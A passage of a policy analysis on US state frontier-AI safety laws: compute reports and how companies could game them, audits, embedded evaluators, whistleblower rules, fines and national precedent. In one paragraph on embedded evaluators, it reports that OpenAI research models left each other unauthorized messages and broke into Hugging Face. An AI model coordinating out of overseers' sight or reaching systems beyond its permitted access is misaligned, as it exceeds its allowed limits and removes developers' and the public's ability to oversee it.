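Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might "quite optimistically" gain about a year for safety research and wider rules. They warn of another loophole besides the exemption for smaller models. Outside startups could do the research with a covered company's models, and the results could then reach the company. A separate package of bills would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium would avoid arguments over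 percentages, but the state would still have to decide which research counted as self-improvement.

### What a compute report would show

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such a report. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose.

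A company with 100,000 identical chips would have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The shares below come from Dean and Larsen's example.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 21% | 15.1 million |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 2.9 million |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 46.1 million |
| Other research | 4% | 2.9 million |
| Idle | 7% | 5.0 million |

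About a tenth of the customer work produces material that the company later uses in training. Dean and Larsen count this work as capability research, which raises capability research's share to 66 percent.

Now suppose the state requires 10 percent for risk reduction. If all of the "other research" qualifies, the company has 8 percent and is 1.44 million chip-hours short. It could make up the difference without reducing any risk:

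- It could relabel about 3 percent of its capability research as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can plausibly count as either.
- It could run the same safety tests over and over on idle chips.
- It could leave customers and idle chips out of the total. The same safety work would then make up 11 percent.
- It could have an outside company do 14.4 million chip-hours of its capability research. Its own total would shrink to 57.6 million, and its safety share would rise to 10 percent.

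A company could also exploit a rule that counts chip-hours without adjusting for speed. If it gave safety researchers 10 percent of its chip-hours on old chips that were a quarter as fast as the rest, they would get only 2.7 percent of its actual computing. SB 27 counts operations instead, but Lifland and colleagues warn that each developer could choose its own method of measuring them. An agency should set one method for all developers.

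An outside auditor could catch some of this. Chip purchases and cloud bills show how many hours the company had available, so missing jobs would leave a gap in the log. Relabeled work is harder to find because the total hours still match. In the first example, relabeled jobs make up 2 percent of all computing but 20 percent of what the company calls risk reduction. A random sample of 30 jobs from the whole log, weighted by the computing they used, would have a 45 percent chance of including a relabeled one. If the auditor sampled only from the risk-reduction category, the chance would be 99.9 percent. The auditor would still need enough expertise to recognize that the job was mislabeled.

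Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 10 percent for safety might actually be using 4 percent.

The report would therefore be better for spotting large changes than for enforcing a small minimum. A jump in research computing from 40 to 65 percent would be hard to explain as a classification error, and could alert officials that a company was speeding up. A minimum share also measures effort instead of results, since a company can devote 10 percent of its computing to safety and still have poor safeguards. Any minimum the state adopts should supplement tests of whether safeguards work.

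### Research, expertise, relocation and secrecy

Limits on research would restrict useful work as well as dangerous work. Dean and Larsen count any project that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their example of a slowdown cuts this category from 66 percent of computing to 20 percent. The company above would have to cut such research from about 47.5 million chip-hours a month to 14.4 million. Supporters reply that slowing this research is the purpose of SB 27, and that the company could use the freed chips for customers. This reply is reasonable if self-improving AI is close and dangerous, but much weaker if it is decades away. AB 1's assessments are easier to justify under either forecast, because they would stop a project only when officials or evaluators had found a problem.

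A percentage cap also treats companies unevenly. At 20 percent, a company with 300,000 chips could use 60,000 for research, while one with 70,000 could use only 14,000. A company could also raise its limit by building more data centers for customers. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, notes that one OpenAI employee has doubts about percentage caps for SB 27. A cap on total research computing would be fairer and harder for companies to escape by expanding, though officials would have to raise it as research needs changed.

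A state emergency office may not be able to make such decisions well. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, proposes that a federal center write risk guidelines for rapid AI progress, and that federal research and intelligence agencies help develop ways to verify what AI companies are doing. Those agencies have expertise that California would struggle to match. But none of them currently has a binding rule to enforce, and California can hire experts. One member of the writing group for the study by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. The office could begin by collecting reports and ordering emergency suspensions, and set research limits only after it has a year of reliable data.

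Developers could also move the regulated work out of California. This is a bigger problem for internal use than for release, because a company can run a private research model anywhere but has to offer its product in California to win customers there. The state could require any developer that sells a frontier model in California to show that it met the rules during training, wherever the training took place. That requirement wouldn't cover a company that sold nothing in the state. Companies might also move the computing and keep their staff in place, since chips are easier to move than researchers, many of whom live in California, so a duty that depended on the location of the data center would be easy to avoid.

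Monthly reports could expose business plans. If a company's training share suddenly rose from 30 to 50 percent, competitors might guess that a new model was coming. The state could collect current figures in confidence and publish only percentages, three months late. It should allow less secrecy in the safety assessments. When a company keeps its most capable model private, no customer or independent researcher can test it, so officials need the full results, not just a summary.

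## Checking compliance and enforcing the standard

Developers write their own frameworks, run most of their own tests and decide which events to report. A standard therefore needs outside checkers, and officials who can act on what the checkers find.

A compliance check establishes whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, while an adequacy check establishes whether those promises are good enough. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with pathogens, and the test allows one attempt per question and no tools. The developer passes a compliance check by running the test, but it should fail an adequacy check because a real attacker could use tools and make many attempts.

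Compliance is easier to check than adequacy because the auditor compares records with written promises and doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Checking adequacy requires a standard to measure the framework against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations.

### Illinois's annual audits

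Illinois is the only state that makes frontier developers hire an auditor. The state Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

In the enrolled text of the Illinois law, the final version that the General Assembly sent to the governor, only the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. Registration, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the ban on false statements begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) correctly put both the framework and the audits in 2028, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions that date only for the audits.

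A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor's report must cover:

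- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements
- any material departures, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority
- the audit team, its conflicts of interest, its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed

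The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The audit checks only compliance. Even the auditor's recommendations concern how to comply, so an auditor who thought a company's biology test was useless would have no duty to say so.

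The compliance check also has weaknesses. The law doesn't define "substantially," so a company that kept 98 of 100 promises might pass even if the two it broke were promises to run tests meant to stop a dangerous release. An auditor can also miss violations by checking too few records. If a framework required 200 tests in a year and the company skipped 10, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one skipped test. Checking 60 would raise the chance to about 97 percent. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, so readers may be able to tell how large the sample was.

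There is no deadline for finishing the audit either. A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish the report well into 2029. A drafter could require the report within, say, six months of the end of each calendar year.

Officials can ask the developer for access to the audit report, but the law allows them only the version "with redactions," so they may never see the full report. Yet another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have some. The law should give both offices the full report on request, at the developer's premises if necessary.

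A developer may also forbid the auditor from copying or keeping materials. This protects trade secrets, but it means nobody could later recheck a doubtful audit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It should also have to keep the evidence behind the report for that long.

### What California enacted and what it dropped

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an earlier version of SB 53 included a similar audit requirement. Large developers would have had to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill, and three other California AI bills also lost audit clauses.

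In a letter quoted by the committee, business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent," with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may conduct them and how. California's two laws of September 2026 are meant to supply some of those rules before requiring any audits.

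SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, allows an organization to accept market-rate fees from a company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

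Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, and Senator McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary. If a developer hires one, the organization can check adequacy, because the state designates it for its expertise in assessing risk. But each organization proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The committee's version of the bill would have dealt with that problem by creating a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to publish a "minimum compliance standard" and a stricter "advanced safety standard." Auditors would have used the first to check whether a system met state law, and independent verification organizations would have used the second to check whether it was substantially safer than the law required.

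Amendments of August 24 removed both the commission and the two standards, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed the change in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes the commission, but the enacted text provides only for working groups, which will help identify existing standards. The Government Operations Agency will report their findings to the legislature.

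The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI. That was a fair objection to a commission covering hospitals, banks and power grids, but it is much weaker against a body that writes standards only for frontier models, which have few developers and a short list of catastrophic risks.

The Business Software Alliance still opposed the amended bill, partly because it set no minimum experience for the organizations and didn't require anyone to validate their methods. The text supports this criticism, since the agency only has to "consider" the listed qualities. The agency can fix the problem by setting firm minimums in its criteria. OpenAI, a member of the group, nevertheless called the two laws a step in the right direction after Newsom signed them.

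The companion law, AB 1405, deals with auditors' conduct. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

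Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favorable report and immediately apply to the company.

The registry could also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for the 2025 version of the bill. If registration fees had to cover all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit with the right experts might not be able to. The state could avoid this problem by charging fees in proportion to audit income.

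Illinois requires audits but has no agency that approves or disciplines the auditors. California will have such an agency, although it requires no audits of frontier developers, and Illinois could accept California's designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. But California's criteria aren't due until the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and its registry is due a year later. SB 813 also defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with "state law." If that means only California law, auditors working under the Illinois act may not have to register.

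### Who chooses the checker

Under AB 1, the state would choose who checks a company's compliance, rather than the company itself. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" who would provide independent oversight of large frontier developers. Mowshowitz sums up the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement."

An embedded evaluator works inside the company throughout the year, so it could notice a problem in time to act. At OpenAI, research models began leaving each other unauthorized messages in May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July. An annual auditor would probably have studied those events months later. An embedded evaluator with access to the monitoring records in May might have understood them before testing resumed, but only if it had the expertise and a duty to alert the state.

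| Scheme | Compliance check | Adequacy check | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Yes | No | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| SB 813 | Optional | Optional, using the checker's own methods | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Developer; the state can also withdraw its designation |
| AB 1 (proposed) | Probably | Probably | State | Left open in the author's summary | Left open in the author's summary |
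| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Partly | Yes | Developer | Developer, with public or pooled funding as a possible alternative | Developer, unless the final rule limits this |

Financial auditing shows why it matters who chooses and dismisses an auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. Even if none of those fees depended on a favorable audit, Andersen had a reason to keep Enron happy. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the power to hire and dismiss a public company's auditor from the company's managers to independent members of its board.

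AI rules need to go further than that. Shareholders lose money when a company's accounts are false, so a board that represents them has a reason to choose a strict auditor. But a catastrophic AI failure would mostly harm people outside the company, and shareholders might even gain from a lenient check that let the company release a profitable model sooner.

The problem is worse in a small market. Brookings counted five to eight companies covered by California's law. If four audit firms shared eight clients equally, each would lose half its income from these audits if one client left. Such an auditor can follow every rule about financial interests and still be afraid to write a critical report.

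A state agency could instead assign the checker from a list of qualified organizations, for a fixed term of perhaps three years. Developers would pay into a common fund, and only the agency could dismiss the checker. A developer could object to an organization because of a conflict of interest, such as work for a rival, but not because it was strict.

When the state assigns evaluators, officials might choose badly or favor an organization for political reasons. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook, so the agency should rotate them. Companies will also worry about outsiders seeing their research. Illinois's confidentiality rules and on-site reviews are a reasonable answer to that concern, provided they don't stop an evaluator from telling the state about a danger.

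### How many auditors there are, and what they need to see

Nobody has published a count of organizations qualified to audit frontier developers. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to significantly reduce the number of eligible auditors. Financial auditors know how to test a company's controls but may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. Singer and colleagues say California still needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem, among other things.

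Experts also change employers. Of the 18 people in lead, writing and advisory roles on Singer and colleagues' study, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are proper, but they show how hard it will be to find specialists with no past or future ties to the companies they check.

The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase audits in, but not to wait for the profession to mature, because few firms will train frontier AI auditors while no customer has to hire one. A handful of audits a year also doesn't require a large profession. Teams could combine an accounting firm's audit staff with specialists from an organization that already tests models, and Illinois's competence rule allows auditors to contract for that expertise.

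The Business Software Alliance prefers internal risk management programs and impact assessments, which companies already use in areas such as privacy. Those tools are useful, but a frontier AI framework is already a risk management program. A second document written by the developer wouldn't show outsiders whether either was accurate.

To check compliance, the checker needs the unredacted framework, test results, security records and release decisions, and must be able to interview staff. To check adequacy, it also needs the model itself, enough computing power to test it thoroughly, and versions with some safeguards turned off, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

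Illinois gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A company could argue that this covers only documents, not interviews or direct use of the model. Anthropic's proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, lists access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give auditors access to personnel. A state should explicitly list model access, answers to questions and access to personnel, and require the auditor to record any request the company refused.

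Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would also publish a review of the developer's risk report and could openly disagree with the report's conclusions. That is better than Illinois's arrangement, in which the developer writes the summary that most people will read.

### Registration and false statements

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The registration statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts for officials. Illinois requires renewal every year and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, every two years. Developers share the cost of running each state's program, and each state will publish a list of registered developers.

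Registration is not a license, because the statement contains nothing about safety and neither law lets officials refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Registration is still useful because it tells officials whom to call during an incident. A legislature could later turn it into a license by requiring a satisfactory audit before each renewal.

A false statement can be easier to prove than a broken promise, since promises are often vague. If a company announces it ran a test and its records show it didn't, the case is fairly simple. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not misstate their compliance with their frameworks.

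The California and Illinois acts both prohibit every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face fines. A startup with a very capable model and little revenue could mislead the public without risking a fine under either act, though general consumer protection law might still apply.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that an auditor would not think to ask about. Their disclosures matter more because, as Bauer-Kahan points out, much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' own voluntary reports.

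Illinois prohibits a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Reports can go to state or federal authorities or to someone inside the company with authority over the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report.

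The term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a model getting around its controls would not qualify. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act largely fills this gap. It protects any employee who, in good faith, tells a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Legislators also amended it to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new law. Contractors may still lack protection, because the new law's whistleblower rules refer only to employees. A drafter should protect anyone who works on a frontier model and reasonably believes it is dangerous.

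The Illinois text also has two apparent drafting errors:

- It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 is about how the act relates to other laws. Another exemption may protect the reports, but an employee deciding whether to come forward shouldn't have to rely on that.
- Its list of violations that can lead to a fine of up to $3 million leaves out retaliation. An employee would have to use the remedies in the Whistleblower Act instead.

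New York's amended law appears to have no whistleblower rules, since Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed account of it lists none. AB 1 would strengthen California's whistleblower rules.

### The size of the fines

| | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
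| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

California's limit for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for that company would be $600 million. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to register, or $365,000 for a whole year.

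The state fines are small compared with the cost of obeying the law. Keeping the 30,000-chip cluster described earlier idle costs about $1.1 million a day. If a company needed ten days to finish a promised test, skipping it would save about $11 million in computing alone. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum fine for a first violation, it would still save about $10 million.

The total fine could be much higher if a court counted many violations. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, limits the fine "per violation" but doesn't define a violation. If a company promised a weekly security test and skipped it for a year, the maximum would be $52 million in California and $154 million in Illinois if a court counted each missed test separately. It would be $1 million in either state if the court treated them as one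 continuing failure.

A drafter should define a violation, for example as each day of noncompliance, and set the maximum penalty as a percentage of revenue. SB 27 would do both. But under a percentage alone, a startup with huge investments and no revenue would pay nothing. The EU's fixed alternative of €15 million addresses this.

Only the state attorneys general can sue for the main fines, but New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency agency can impose the $1,000-a-day penalties directly. Illinois's act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, and California lets only its Attorney General seek penalties.

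Leaving enforcement to a single elected official prevents a flood of lawsuits over minor paperwork, but makes it depend on that official's budget and priorities. People harmed by a model can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence. SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. The bill's first version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The legislature was right to drop that, since a weak certificate could have protected developers from victims' claims. The remaining rule still gives developers a reason to get a good audit, because damages after a disaster could far exceed any of the state fines.

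### Orders, suspension and reputation

A fine punishes a violation but doesn't necessarily end it. When a model is dangerous, the power to make the company run the missing test or take the model offline is more useful. The penalty sections in California and Illinois provide only for monetary penalties. An attorney general might get a court order under general laws on unfair business practices, but a frontier AI statute should grant that power directly so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

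Suspension is also a much stronger deterrent. If a model brings in $10 billion a year, ten days offline costs its developer about $274 million in sales, and customers may switch to a competitor and stay there. AB 1's emergency orders would let California suspend training and internal use as well as release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quoted. He compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high safety standards. Two years earlier, Anthropic had written that it was not yet obvious which tests would be appropriate or effective.

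Because suspension is so disruptive, officials may hesitate to use it, and if they have no other penalty, they will probably ignore most violations. They need smaller penalties for late reports and missing records, and the power to seek a court order against a company that won't correct a problem. Suspension should be reserved for serious danger or repeated defiance, but officials need that power because small fines alone can't stop a reckless company.

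Reputation can work faster than any of these. Business customers may avoid a developer with a bad audit, and researchers may refuse to work there. But this pressure depends on the public learning what happened, and the state laws keep incident reports confidential and allow redactions in audit reports. The pressure is also weaker on a company that already has a reputation for taking risks, or whose customers care mainly about price and performance. Publishing results in a common format would help, because readers could compare companies without studying hundreds of pages. Illinois has made a start by requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

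### Enforcement so far

California is the only state whose law is already in force. Its known enforcement has centered on the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in in September 2026 and sued the company in November. No public action appears to have followed the allegation in February that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

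Outsiders can't tell whether the Attorney General rejected that complaint, is still investigating it or never had the staff to examine it. The legislature could require a yearly public count of complaints received, investigations opened and closed, and penalties collected that doesn't name companies officials have cleared. New York and Illinois could adopt the same rule before their first cases, since neither can enforce its law until January 1, 2027.

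## How a state standard becomes a precedent for national policy

State officials can enforce a frontier AI law only where their state has jurisdiction, but the law can still shape policy for the whole country in four ways:

- Companies may follow one state's rule everywhere because that is easier than treating each state differently.
- Other states may copy the text.
- The law may produce evidence that Congress lacks.
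- Federal drafters may take over definitions that a state has already tried.

Copying is the only one of these for which SB 53 already has a strong record.

### Following one state's rule everywhere

When a developer publishes a framework online to comply with California's SB 53, people in every state can read it. Developers also tend to sell the same model throughout the country, so a test or safeguard that California required would usually affect customers in other states too.

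It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed what companies do, because the leading developers published safety frameworks before the law required them and the EU asks for similar documents. The law's publication requirement benefits readers everywhere, but there is little public evidence so far that the law has made models safer.

Companies won't apply every state rule nationwide. Using one framework for all 50 states adds almost no expense, but a company that applied SB 27's proposed cap on research computing to all its data centers could lose its lead over competitors, so it would have a strong reason to move the work out of the state instead.

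### How New York and Illinois copied SB 53

New York replaced its original RAISE Act with text based on California's SB 53 about six months after Governor Newsom signed it. Illinois followed about three months later. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's change "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect," the tendency of other states to follow California's rules.

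New York's copying extends to small details. *California SB 53* states an aim of greater openness, then adds, "but collective safety will depend in part" on the care that developers take. The New York State Senate used the same sentence, changing only "but" to "and." New York's law also has a section titled "Loss of equity," which matches an exemption that California lawmakers added late in their negotiations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption covers risks that would reduce the value of equity, so a crash in a company's share price wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

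| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | Same four | Same four |
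| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

The definitions barely changed, but the duties grew. Large developers register in New York by filing a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to renew the statement early if a frontier model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. Illinois included whistleblower rules, which New York had dropped.

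When states copy a definition, they also copy its mistakes. Late in the negotiations, California lawmakers limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. New York and Illinois copied the limit. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that exposed the problem. All three legislatures now need to fix the definition.

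### What state and international rules have in common

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked at how far this agreement extends. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals as they stood in June 2026. Six are state laws or bills, including SB 1047. The others are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. Four measures appear in all nine:

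- a written safety framework
- publication of the framework, often with redactions
- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities
- measures to reduce the risks

Congress could adopt these four without inventing anything. But the nine agree mostly on process. They differ on which companies and models to cover, which risks to include, and how much harm counts as catastrophic. The EU code, for example, includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the US states leave out.

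Many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped shape the nine, according to CSIS, so the nine did not arrive at the same idea independently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU code. CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. That makes them politically practical but doesn't show that they prevent catastrophes.

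CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect." Once California had a version that industry could accept, New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it. New York had also considered requiring outside evaluations, but dropped the requirement after fierce opposition.

The effect has limits, since Illinois required the outside audits that California and New York had rejected. CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, which understates how far the state departed from SB 53. CSIS also found in June that requirements to be able to shut down a model had lost support, but by November Newsom was proposing emergency shutdown powers (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

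The three states that wrote or copied this text all have Democratic governors, so its appeal to Republican states is largely untested. Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, introduced a frontier AI bill there in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS reported a year later that the bill was not close to passing.

### Evidence and definitions for Congress

In their Carnegie study of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can give federal policymakers real-world evidence. Little of that evidence is public yet, since even California's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. Legislators have learned more from the Hugging Face break-in than from any official summary, and the public learned of it from the companies' own announcements. The break-in also exposed gaps in how the states define an incident, which Congress can avoid repeating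 in a federal law.

States could also learn more from the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Allowing federal officials to read them too would give Congress's advisers better information than the anonymized summaries provide.

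The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft released in June, offers clearer signs that federal drafters are borrowing from state laws. CSIS found that the draft organizes its frontier AI rules around the same elements as the state bills. It also includes independent verification organizations, an idea that CSIS reports Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. If CSIS is right, California's claim to have created the first state scheme for such organizations is wrong. But nobody has formally introduced the draft in Congress.

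State legislators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's now-revoked executive order. If Congress adopts it, the threshold will have returned to federal law by way of the states.

Companies have had to apply these definitions since January 2026, but no court appears to have ruled on what they mean, so none can fairly be called tested. Federal drafters should treat the state text as a draft with some known faults.

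### Two earlier California precedents

California adopted the country's first tailpipe emission standards in 1966. The next year, Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles but let California apply for a waiver, because it had acted first and had severe smog. In 1977, Congress allowed other states to adopt standards identical to California's, and more than a dozen eventually did. The federal government coordinated its 2010 greenhouse gas standards for cars with California, which agreed to treat automakers that met the federal standards as meeting its own.

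California's special place in federal law was less secure than it looked. In June 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking the waivers for the state's zero-emission car rule and two truck rules. California sued the same day.

The state's data-breach law instead spread through other states. It passed in 2002 and, from July 2003, required companies to tell Californians when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After officials elsewhere objected, it notified about 110,000 people in other states too. Other legislatures then began passing similar laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to do so. Congress has passed rules for some industries, such as health care, but no general federal law has replaced the state laws, so companies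 still have to deal with 50 sets of definitions and deadlines.

Both cases show that a state can lead national policy for decades, but neither is a close match for frontier AI. Engineers can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile, so states that copied California's standards knew how much pollution they were allowing. A state that copies SB 53 would require a procedure for managing risk, but no particular level of safety. California's car rules also had the support of a large specialist agency. Congress wrote the waiver for those rules into law, but no current federal law guarantees similar treatment for SB 53.

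Data breaches are common, and most do limited damage, so states could learn from thousands of cases and improve their laws over 16 years. They can't wait to learn from a series of AI catastrophes. Telling people about a breach also helps them protect themselves afterwards, whereas many frontier AI rules have to work before anything goes wrong.

For years, carmakers built separate versions of their cars for California and the rest of the country. But training a separate frontier model for one state would be far too expensive, so a strict California rule on training could affect the whole country more directly than the state's car rules did.

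### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its plan for turning state laws into a national standard "reverse federalism." Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, described the plan in a May 2026 interview, reported in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws that together worked like a national one. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) added a final step, in which Congress would adopt the states' shared requirements, expand federal testing, and override state laws on the same risks.

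*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes how California established the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* had warned that inconsistent state rules would slow US companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. The two positions are compatible as long as the states pass nearly identical laws that OpenAI can accept.

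Critics object that this gives a regulated company too much influence over its own rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concludes that AI companies are "now dictating their own rules." Lehane told Politico that the plan was modeled on the tech industry's success with state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways because they prevented people from suing over violations. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

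Campaign spending adds to the suspicion. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have spent heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. According to Politico, a super PAC network funded partly by Brockman spent well over $1 million opposing the congressional campaign of the New York law's lead sponsor.

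OpenAI's conduct in Illinois counts in its favor. Calvin had expected the company to push for a bill without audits and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed one that required them. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Whatever a company's motives, legislators should judge the text it supports by what it would do as a national rule.

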